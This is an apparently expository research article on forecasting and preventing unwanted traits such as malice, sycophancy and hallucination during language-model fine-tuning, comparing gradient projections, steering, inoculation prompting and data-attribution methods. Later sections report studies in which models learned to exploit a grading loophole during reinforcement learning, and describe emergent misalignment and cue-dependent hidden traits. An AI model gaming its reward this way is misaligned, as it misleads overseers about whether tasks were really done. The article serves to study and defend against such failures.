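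This may also help explain why neutralising failed on the "evil" data. A model trained on insecure code can fit its data by learning only to write insecure code. When the training answers are themselves malicious, the model has no comparably narrow option, and any way of fitting them is likely to produce the trait. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the gradient component also failed in one of Casademunt's models and in Nadaf's, where a narrow option was available in principle.

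Drake and Eberstadt provide separate evidence that the direction of an activation shift matters. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a misalignment vector. Steering raised the share of misaligned answers after training from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three random seeds. Random vectors of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%. This is consistent with the weights learning to counteract the steering. In the simple model, steering at ε = −2 would end with a = 2.75, compared with 0.75 in undefended training.

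CAFT may be less prone to this reversal because it removes the gradient along the deleted direction, but later layers and other directions could still compensate. Before deleting a direction, a developer should therefore measure the average projection of the training data's activations onto it, and use steering to check whether positive or negative values correspond to more of the trait. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero would remove most of the steering effect while still blocking the gradient.

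## Cases where the sign or the size misleads

Grant and colleagues measured the push for seven traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using each trait's own training data and persona vector. They then trained the model on each dataset under three conditions: no defence, preventative steering and inoculation prompting. The table shows the gradient cosine at layer 20 before training, how much each defence changed it, and the trait scores. Steering used ε = 9 for hallucination and ε = 2 for the other traits.

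| Trait | Cosine, undefended | Score before and after undefended training | Change in cosine, steering | Score, steered | Change in cosine, prompting | Score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" | +0.0122 | 0.0 → 91.6 | −0.0336 | 32.8 | −0.0099 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | 1.6 → 94.2 | −0.0220 | 37.1 | −0.0057 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | +0.0090 | 20.4 → 99.3 | −0.0526 | 86.0 | −0.0033 | 60.7 |
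| Pirate speech | +0.0233 | 0.0 → 87.9 | −0.0750 | 0.0 | −0.0381 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | +0.0011 | 1.2 → 79.2 | +0.0004 | 0.0 | −0.0029 | 0.9 |
| Capital letters | +0.0055 | 0.0 → 97.8 | −0.0293 | 0.0 | −0.0116 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | +0.0062 | 77.7 → 88.7 | −0.0393 | 67.5 | −0.0115 | 78.5 |

The undefended push had the right sign for six of the seven traits. Always predicting an increase would have been right for all seven, because every dataset consists of answers meant to show the trait. Across the seven traits, the size of the cosine has a rank correlation of −0.14 with the rise in the trait score, although most scores end so close to the ceiling that there is little variation to predict.

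### Learning a trait against the push

For sycophancy, the cosine of −0.0013, taken literally, implies that training would make the model less sycophantic, but the trait score rose from 1.6 to 94.2. A cosine this small is more like no forecast than a wrong one, and the summed projection could have either sign here.

The vector may be part of the cause, because even ordinary answers seem to produce a small push toward weakening it. That could hide a push from the sycophantic answers toward strengthening it. Measuring the push on ordinary answers to the sycophancy questions would show the size of this offset. The difference between the two datasets would isolate the effect of the flattery, though it wouldn't show which way the whole run will move the model.

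Training can change a trait even when the push is near zero. Neutralising the push hardly affected how well the model learned malice. The change in the push was more informative than its starting sign. Steering lowered the sycophancy cosine to −0.0233, and the trait score after training fell to 37.1.

The test fails more clearly for hallucination on Qwen3-4B. Grant and colleagues compared hallucination with pirate speech, using the cosine of the averaged gradient at the 26th of 36 layers.

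| Qwen3-4B | Pirate speech | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine without a defence | +0.1947 | −0.1406 |
| Cosine with steering, ε = 3 | −0.1406 | −0.1820 |
| Score, undefended | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| Score, steered at ε = 3 | 2.5 | 98.5 |
| Score, random vector of the same length | 89.2 | 99.4 |

Grant and colleagues count both columns as successes for the diagnostic. They say steering defends against a trait by reversing training's push to amplify it. The diagnostic correctly predicted that steering would work for pirate speech, which had such a push, and do nothing for hallucination, which did not. But a developer who wants to know whether ordinary training will make the model hallucinate would read hallucination's −0.1406 as a prediction of less hallucination. That prediction would be wrong, because the undefended model scored 99.2 for hallucination.

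The cosine of −0.14 is small, but not small enough to explain this result. The residual stream of Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so a random vector's cosine with the averaged gradient would typically be about 0.02 in magnitude, one-seventh as large. The cosine was also negative at all five layers tested. The push along this vector does seem to have been attenuating, even though the model learned the trait.

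Even the narrower rule that steering fails when the push is already attenuating has an exception. On Qwen2.5-7B, the push on sycophancy was slightly attenuating at the start, yet steering removed more than half of the sycophancy the model would have learned.

The most likely explanation is that the hallucination vector misses much of what the model learns from the data. The vector comes from answers in which the model was told to invent facts. It may partly measure how detailed those answers are, for example, while the model learns from the training data not to admit ignorance. A short undefended run would test this. If the trait score rises while the activations don't move, or move backward along the vector, the model is learning the trait in some other way.

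### A reversal that does not protect

On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector reduced the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0, although the gradient measurements made the vector look like a good candidate. The push is amplifying without a defense, and adding the vector reverses it at a strength of about 1.14. At ε = 9 the cosine is −0.0436, more strongly attenuating than for "evil" at its usual setting. Prompting reduced the score to 60.7, even though it left the push amplifying, at about +0.0057.

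Steering also failed to remove hallucination from a model that already had it, so the problem is probably the direction rather than the starting point. A developer could check this by subtracting the vector from the activations of an undefended, fine-tuned model while it writes. If the model still invents facts, its hallucinations don't depend much on that direction, and a push along it has little effect on them.

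A vector can also measure the wrong thing. The first "evil" vector for Qwen3-4B separated refusals from normal answers. Training on malicious answers should make a model refuse less, so it would probably weaken activation along this vector, and anyone who trusted the label would predict a less malicious model. Steering with the vector had no effect as a defence.

Steering the untrained model can reveal this kind of mistake. The first vector made the model's text incoherent, while the replacement raised its trait score to 42.8 at ε = 2.

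A useful vector can also fail a steering test. Adding the pirate vector to the original Qwen3-4B at a strength of 3 produced almost no pirate speech, with a score of 0.1. But the same vector at the same strength was an excellent defence, and the forecast from its gradient was correct. Failing the steering test is therefore not conclusive, although passing it is a reason for more confidence in a vector.

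### The effect of the final normalisation

The choice of layer can distort a reading too, most of all at the top of the network. Before the final matrix scores the vocabulary, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct applies RMSNorm, which divides the residual-stream vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling the last block's output h makes no difference after this step, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So for any positive number c:

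L(ch) = L(h)

Differentiating with respect to c, and then setting c to 1, gives:

∂L/∂h · h = 0

At the last layer, the activation gradient is perpendicular to the activation h at every token, so any part of the trait direction v that lies along h contributes nothing to the push. If v has a cosine of 0.8 with h, the cosine between v and the gradient at that token can't exceed 0.6. If v lies very close to h, the sign of the push depends entirely on the small part of v perpendicular to h, which may have little to do with the trait.

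The normalisation also affects the gradient's size. Doubling the length of h halves the gradient, so tokens with long activations contribute less to a summed projection.

This perpendicularity doesn't hold at layer 20, but a related effect remains. Each later block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. Multiplying the layer-20 activations by c at every position therefore has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the outputs of all later blocks by c. The total push along the activations themselves is:

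Σₜ gₜ · hₜ = −dL/dc at c = 1

The gradient along the average activation shows whether the model would predict the text better if its later blocks contributed less. This has no particular connection to malice or flattery, but it will affect the gradient along any persona vector v that overlaps with the average activation. A sensible check is to remove the component of v along the average activation and see whether the gradient along the rest of v has the same sign.

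If the gradient at the last layer isn't perpendicular to the stored activation, the code may have saved the activation after the normalisation instead of before it.

### The reaction to an added vector

An attenuating push along a vector one has just added is weak evidence that the vector will work as a defence. Grant and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the "evil" vector, at ε = 2. The push along the random direction went from near zero to attenuating, a larger change than the "evil" vector produced along its own direction, but the random vector was useless as a defence.

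This is what one would expect from the shape of the loss. Along an arbitrary direction u, the loss starts out nearly flat, but a large displacement either way disrupts the model's predictions. As a rough approximation:

L(ε) = L(0) + ½kε²

push along u = −kε

The push is attenuating for any positive ε because training tends to undo the disruption. A developer should therefore measure the push along the trait vector and use a random vector of the same length as a control. In Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the push along the "evil" vector stayed amplifying with the random vector but became attenuating with the "evil" vector.

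That comparison still favours the "evil" vector, because some of the reversal is the ordinary reaction to adding it. A better test adds one trait's vector and measures along another's. When Grant and colleagues added the sycophancy vector on "evil" data at ε = 5, the push along the "evil" vector was still amplifying (+0.007 at layer 20), and the trained model still scored 81.4 for malice. In the reverse test, adding the "evil" vector made the push along the sycophancy vector attenuating and cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. The two vectors have similar lengths, and their overlap is the same whichever one is added, so a general reaction to added vectors doesn't easily explain the asymmetry. However, these results cover only one pair of traits.

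The reaction was erratic for Spanish, with a cosine of −0.0923 at ε = 1.5, +0.0015 at ε = 2 and −0.0534 at ε = 3. Steering at ε = 2 blocked Spanish completely, but a developer who measured the cosine only at that value would see a very slightly amplifying push and expect the defence to fail.

At that strength the vector has raised the loss by 4.5 nats per token, which makes each token about 90 times less likely on average. As the strength increases, the loss rises steeply, levels off between strengths of about 1.75 and 2.1, and then rises again. On this flat stretch the push is amplifying for some sequences and attenuating for others, so the mean push is close to zero. The slope there doesn't show that the loss is much lower at small strengths. The loss curve for capital letters was also irregular.

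Measuring the cosine at several strengths and plotting it alongside the loss would reveal the problem. For Spanish, a modest strength of 0.5 gave a cosine of −0.0069, which has the expected sign. If the sign varies a lot across sequences, that also suggests the mean isn't a good summary.

### Larger changes and weaker defences

Even when every sign is right, you can't rank the defences by how much the push changes. The next table gives results for "evil" on three other models.

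| Model and defence | Change in cosine | Trait score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, steering at ε = 6 | −0.0680 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steering at ε = 9 | −0.0632 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one prompt | −0.0098 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, steering at ε = 3 | −0.0360 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, steering at ε = 9 | −0.0385 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one prompt | −0.0103 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ten prompts | −0.0090 | 64.1 |
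| Qwen3-4B, steering at ε = 2 | −0.0420 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, one prompt | −0.0117 | 2.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at ε = 6 changed the push about seven times as much as a single prompt did, but the prompt was a much better defence. Prompts alter the gradient in many directions besides v, and prompting still protected Qwen2.5-7B with the component along v deleted. The cosine measures only a small part of what a prompt does, so there is no reason to expect the same change in cosine to bring the same protection from both methods.

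The cosine is also a poor guide when only the steering strength changes. Raising ε from 6 to 9 on Llama-3.1-8B made the change in cosine slightly smaller but cut the trait score by more than half. On Qwen2.5-14B, tripling the strength hardly changed the cosine but lowered the trait score by 40 points.

A cosine ignores length, so it can level off while the summed push keeps growing. Even the summed push may not rank defences well, because how far the activations end up moving seems to depend mainly on how much of the vector the weights have to offset. ε is a simpler way to compare two runs with the same vector.

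### One prompt or several

The two prompted runs on Qwen2.5-14B had nearly the same gradient cosine, but their trait scores were 0.9 and 64.1. The runs differed in whether every training example carried the same prompt or each carried one of ten, chosen at random.

Grant and colleagues studied this most closely for sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B, where the undefended score was 94.1.

| Prompts during training | Gradient cosine | Trait score |
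|---|---|---|
| One (nine separate runs) | −0.0112 to −0.0042 | 2.3 to 14.1, mean 5.6 |
| Three | −0.0064 | 41.1 |
| Four strongly worded | −0.0101 | 52.6 |
| Five | −0.0063 | 79.5 |

The most striking case is the set of four, whose members gave trait scores of 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 and 14.1 when used alone and 52.6 when mixed. The cosine for a set is the average over its members, so it can't reflect any effect of mixing.

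A simple model shows how runs can start identically and end far apart. The input to a linear layer is the sum of a question part and a prompt part. Any two question parts have an inner product of 0.5. The prompt parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to the question parts and to each other. Every descent direction points along v, and training stops when the activations on the training examples have moved a distance of 1.

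By the one-layer formula, each update moves activations in proportion to 0.5 + 1 under the prompt used for that update, but only to 0.5 under another prompt or none. With n prompts used equally often, the average on the training examples is 0.5 + 1/n. When training stops, the activations without any prompt have therefore moved:

0.5 / (0.5 + 1/n)

This is 0.33 for one prompt, 0.60 for three and 0.83 for ten. The first step moves the unprompted activations equally far in every case. The runs diverge because a model trained on a single prompt fits the data sooner, so the errors that drive learning run out before much of the change carries over to unprompted questions.

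A developer can't detect this difference from a reading at the start, but could take one update under one prompt and measure the movement under the others. If the movement is much smaller under those prompts, results from single prompts won't carry over to the set.

### Traits that appear only with a cue

The simple model implies, implausibly, that a fixed prompt about bananas would protect the language model just as well as one about malice, because training can tie the new behaviour to either prompt. Researchers disagree about how much of inoculation prompting's effect arises this way.

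In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call the effect conditionalization. By their definition, a model has conditionalized a trait on a pattern if it shows the trait much more strongly when the prompt contains the pattern than under varied prompts without it. They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation prompting and added irrelevant prompts as controls. When a model learned two traits at once, such as writing in French and being playful, training with an irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed some of the traits at test time. When the two traits were writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither.

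Riché and Warncke also replaced each fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings. This usually brought back the trait the developer wanted to keep, but in most experiments the unwanted trait returned too. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the protection in at least some cases. They couldn't determine how much, and they ran only one random seed per condition.

By contrast, neutral instructions and random facts gave almost no protection on Grant and colleagues' "evil" data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study of three models with 6.9 billion weights each, also reports that prompts asking for the trait reduce emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts do. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time, which is hard to explain if the prompt only switches the trait on.

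But Grant and colleagues also found clear signs that the trait depended on context. Their training examples all carried the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the models with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's trait score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the prompted model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the remaining malice in the two defended models apparently depended on the training prompt, even though that prompt is unrelated to malice.

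A prompt about one trait can also stop a model from learning another. Tan and colleagues present inoculation as selective because their model learned to write in capitals without learning to write in Spanish. Grant and colleagues tried the same Spanish prompt on Qwen2.5-7B with their own recipe and the model's own Spanish answers. It suppressed both traits, and the share of capital letters fell from 97% to 3%. With translated answers and Tan and colleagues' recipe, the prompt was selective again, and the model kept 98% of the capitalisation. Selectivity therefore depends partly on training details, such as which tokens count in the loss.

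Other experiments tested for the suppressed trait after training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five datasets of bad advice, with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. The second figure may overstate what the training left behind, because an untrained model may also misbehave when told to be evil.

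Cues that don't ask for bad behaviour are more revealing. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 2% of cases without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Some test prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%. In a related experiment, even an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a method that uses an invented token as the cue. Prompts that negated the cue often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the size of the effect varied widely between random seeds.

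Context dependence complicates tests of the gradient forecast. A push measured with the training prompt reflects what the model learns from the data under that prompt, but the model is usually evaluated without it. If the push is attenuating and the trained model behaves well in that evaluation, the forecast looks correct even if the model has learned the trait and would show it when cued. A fairer test would score both the original and trained models under the training prompt, paraphrases of it, and unrelated prompts.

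Activations can help choose those prompts. For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues compared the activation at the last token before the answer with the average for the inoculated training examples. On the 7-billion-weight model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' text. For capital letters, it was 0.90, compared with −0.24 for text. These results suggest testing the prompts whose activations are closest to the training average, even when the wording looks harmless. They are correlations on two behaviours in one family of models, so they don't show that the similarity causes the trait to return.

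## Other ways to forecast or measure a change along a direction

The gradient projection is one of several ways to forecast or measure how training moves a model along a direction. Some alternatives need only activations, so they take less compute. Others follow each example's effect through the weights, which takes more compute but is more complete.

### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

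Anthropic's projection difference needs a persona vector v and the training data. The untrained model first writes its own answer to each training question. The developer then averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and compares the two averages along v:

D = v · (mean activation on the training answer − mean activation on the model's own answer)

If the training answer has a projection of 12 and the model's own answer has 3, D is 9. If the model's own answer has 11, D is only 1, because the model already writes that way.

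Anthropic's researchers found that a dataset's average D was a good predictor of the trait score after fine-tuning on it. They also used D to pick examples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the conversations with the highest D increased the trait more than training on random ones. This usually held even after another language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait, so D can detect signs of a trait that a reader would miss.

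D is closely related to the gradient, which is easiest to see at the last layer. Write uₖ for the vector the model uses to score token k, and pₖ for that token's probability. If y is the token that came next, the descent direction, ignoring the final normalisation, is:

g = u_y − Σₖ pₖuₖ

This is the vector for the actual token minus the average vector for the tokens the model predicted. Both g and D compare the data with what the model would have generated, so both should be small on average if the model already generates text like the data.

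Unlike the gradient, D does not depend on the training objective. If a developer rewards bluntness instead of flattery, the gradient along a flattery vector reverses sign, but D for the same text does not change. D also includes any difference in tone or length that lies along v.

### Tracing an example's effect through the weights

An influence function estimates how one training example affects a chosen quantity φ, such as the loss on a test answer. Imagine giving the example z slightly more weight in training and letting the model's weights settle at the new optimum. The resulting rate of change in φ is:

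I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how far the weights move before they settle. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have seven billion rows and columns, so practical methods approximate it. The formula assumes that training has reached an optimum, but a short fine-tuning run usually doesn't reach one.

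Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take φ to be the projection v · h on a test prompt, so the score estimates how an example changes the model along a direction. They then derive the gradient projection from this score by simplifying it. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives, up to sign:

I(z) ≈ vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∂L/∂h

This is the same calculation as the forecast with a second backward pass, described earlier, but applied to a new prompt. Replacing the product of the two Jacobians with the identity gives v · ∂L/∂h, the push with its sign reversed. The push is therefore a simplified influence function that leaves out the curvature of the loss and the similarity between training and test inputs.

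Kowal and colleagues then treat the projection difference as an approximation to the gradient projection. This step is more an analogy than a derivation, although the last-layer formula above makes it plausible.

The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples. The vector filter leaves the model's own answers out of the projection difference, so it measures only how far each training answer lies along v.

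| Method | What it needs besides the data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Persona vector | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Persona vector, the model's own answers | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Test answer, weight gradients | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Test prompt, direction, weight gradients | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the influence methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian. The comparison also leaves out the plain gradient projection, which needs a forward and a backward pass but no new answers. The projection would probably take two or three times as long as the vector filter.

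To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistaken maths. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and trained again. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the maths data, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

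That failure makes sense because the model need not represent a mistaken sum as malicious. The harm comes from how training changes the weights to reproduce the mistake, and activations on the text may not reveal that change. The gradient projection might do better because it depends on the model's errors, but it still doesn't account for how an update on maths problems affects the model's answers to questions about ethics.

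The low-compute methods did better on a real dataset of human-written conversations with an assistant. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave a malice score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well. But both scores are very low, so there was little malice to prevent.

### Finding traits that nobody suspected

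A persona vector is useful only if the developer already has a trait in mind. Bhalla and colleagues instead search for whatever concepts a model will learn from a dataset. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The gradient projection extends easily to DPO. Let s₊ and s₋ be the summed projections for the chosen and rejected answers, each computed with the ordinary loss on that answer. At the first step, the push from the pair is:

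P = (β/2)(s₊ − s₋)

Here β is a positive constant in the DPO loss. A pair gives an amplifying push if making the chosen answer more likely moves the model further along v than making the rejected answer more likely.

Bhalla and colleagues compare activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. They group related features into clusters and measure whether each cluster is more active on the chosen or the rejected answers. They predict that DPO will strengthen the clusters that are more active on the chosen answers.

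Goodfire tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The predictions matched the changes in the trained model's answers with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. R² fell to 0.58 for predictions about particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect was harder to detect. The overall fit is close, but it comes from one model and from prompts in the training dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which also promotes the company's software, describes the method as predicting the effects of reinforcement learning, but the tests used DPO.

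The search found that training on Dolci would make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed this. It also found a group of pairs that rewarded stories about characters passing gas in a pond and killing the fish, which developers would be unlikely to think of extracting a persona vector for.

Fixing these problems was harder than finding them. One approach is reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score s from the reward r:

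r′ = r − λs

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a negative λ rewards the concept instead. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering toward refusal on the chosen answers during training weakened the refusal vector's effect on the trained model, which fits the earlier evidence that training adjusts the weights to counteract an added vector.

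Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent four narrow behaviours, including flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The best intervention reduced each of them on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links. Penalising one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually made other kinds less common too. A developer who can accurately forecast a change along one direction may therefore not be able to make that change without causing others.

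### Older methods that use the same derivative

The gradient projection has close relatives in work that explains a finished model's outputs. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) traces the idea of concept vectors to Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to an image classifier's recognition of zebras, a researcher trains a linear probe to separate the network's activations on striped images from its activations on random ones. The probe's weight vector is the concept vector v. The researcher then computes the derivative of the zebra score f along v for each zebra image:

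S = ∇f(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. Computing it takes one backward pass per image. Replacing the zebra score with the negative of the training loss turns S into the push at one position. TCAV measures how a fixed model responds to a concept, while the push is a forecast of how the model will change. The TCAV score also depends only on the sign of each derivative, so many tiny positive values can outweigh a few large negative ones.

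Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping an activation. In ordinary activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation h′ from one run into the other in place of h, and measures the change in some output m. Every swap needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all of them from a single backward pass:

Δm ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

If m is the loss and the difference h′ − h is εv, the estimate is −ε times the push at that position.

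All three methods use a slope at one point, so they can be badly wrong about large changes. One cause is saturation. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. Lowering x by 12 would reduce the weight to 0.002, but the slope predicts a drop of only 0.03. Saturation can also cause a push near zero. If the layers that respond to a trait are saturated, a small movement along v has almost no effect, but a larger one could have a large effect.

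Curvature can even give the forecast the wrong sign. In the simple quadratic model of the loss on "evil" data, where k is the curvature, extrapolating the slope at the start predicts that steering at ε = 2 will lower the loss by 1.5k. The loss instead rises by 0.5k, because that strength is well past the minimum.

Averaging the push over several steering strengths between 0 and ε largely corrects the estimate for steering. The same method can't correct a forecast of training, because nobody knows in advance what path the weights will take after the first step.

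### Measuring activations during training

At each checkpoint, a developer can project the model's activations onto the persona vector and compare the result with the original model's projection. This needs only a forward pass and measures movement that has already happened. It is particularly useful late in training, when the gradient cosine has shrunk.

The developer has to choose which text to run through each checkpoint. Grant and colleagues used the same training text for every model, so any change in the projection came from the weights. If each checkpoint writes its own answers, the projection also changes with the text. Measuring it this way is closer to behaviour, but may add little to what a judge could tell from reading the answers.

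*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tracks several directions during reinforcement learning on programming problems. The models could earn a high reward by exploiting a loophole in the grading instead of solving the problem. To get a "shortcut" direction, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday matters, one with the intention to take an illegitimate shortcut and one without, and took the difference between the mean activations. The average projection of the models' activations onto this direction rose as they exploited the loophole more often, and stayed flat in runs without the loophole.

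The direction also separated individual responses that used the loophole from those that did not. The response that used it had the higher projection in 97% of comparisons, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style gave 51% to 57%, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the behaviour less closely.

Reusing one vector throughout training seems reasonable in this setting. When Wu and Tang extracted the directions again after reinforcement learning, their cosine with the originals was at least 0.99. Pretraining changes the vectors more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors for different traits were already distinct at the earliest checkpoints it examined, but kept changing before they stabilised. A vector that keeps its direction may still lose some of its effect on behaviour, so the steering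 test is worth repeating at the end of a run.

A projection can also move the opposite way from behaviour. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward penalised sycophancy, as scored by a judge model. The judge's score fell in both runs, but the projection onto the sycophancy vector rose slightly. Running the trained model's answers through the original model gave almost the same rise, so the rise came from the text of the answers. When the reward also penalised the projection, the projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score did not fall significantly.

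Wu and Tang had more success when they used their direction in the reward. Penalising responses with a high "shortcut" projection reduced use of the loophole from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini. But once training optimises against a projection, a low value is no longer independent evidence of good behaviour, so the developer should keep at least one other measure out of the reward.

Most experiments on persona vectors also use data that consistently shows one trait. Such narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes them. Projections may therefore be less reliable on the varied data that developers normally use.

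### Comparing the weights

A contrastive weight direction does for weights what a persona vector does for activations. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite, then subtracts:

w = θ_trait − θ_opposite

After the run of interest, the developer takes the cosine between w and the total change in the weights. A positive value suggests that the run changed the model in a similar way to training on the trait. With LoRA, the comparison should use the product BA, because different pairs of A and B can give the same model.

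This method requires two extra fine-tuning runs, but comparing the weights afterwards needs no prompts, which helps when a trait appears only with an unusual cue. In tests on models with emergent misalignment, the cosine with an "evil" weight direction usually distinguished models trained on harmful data from controls, with a few unexplained exceptions. However, the cosine is a single number that is hard to act on, and it could miss misalignment that changes the weights differently from training on the examples used to build w.

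The way weights change during training can be informative even without a trait direction. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the main directions of the weight updates during reinforcement learning on maths problems. These directions changed substantially more in runs where the model learned to exploit the reward than in clean runs. Restricting the gradients to directions from a clean run delayed the exploitation. A large change in these directions could warn a developer that something has gone wrong, but the developer would need other evidence to work out what.

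### Choosing measurements for a new dataset

Suppose a team plans to spend several days fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter chat model on 50,000 customer-support conversations and suspects that the data will make the model sycophantic.

The team should start by extracting the persona vector and checking it by steering, since most of the other measurements depend on it. It can then compute the projection difference on 1,000 random conversations, which would take two or three minutes at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured. Reading the highest-scoring conversations would show whether they contain flattery or merely a polite tone.

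Next, the team should measure the gradient projection on a few hundred of the same conversations. As controls, they should also measure it for unrelated persona vectors and on the model's own ordinary answers to the same customers.

Whatever these forecasts show, the team should train for perhaps 100 steps on a sample of the data and have a judge score the model's answers to new questions, because both forecasts have failed in known cases and a short run tests the trait directly. The team should also project the activations onto the vector, using the same text before and after this short run. If the sycophancy score rises but the projection does not, the team should stop relying on the vector for this dataset.

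If the short run makes the model sycophantic, the team can rank all 50,000 conversations by projection difference in about two hours, remove the highest-ranked ones, and repeat the short run. Concept Influence would take about 16 hours for the full dataset, plus the work on the Hessian, so it is worth using only if the faster ranking fails. The best way to check any ranking is to retrain on the changed data. Goodfire did this with DPO data for the OLMo 2 models, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples or swapping their chosen and rejected answers before retraining.

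During the full run, the team should score answers and project activations at every checkpoint, since a trait can appear after the first 100 steps. The team should use test questions both similar to and different from the support conversations, in case the model flatters only customers.
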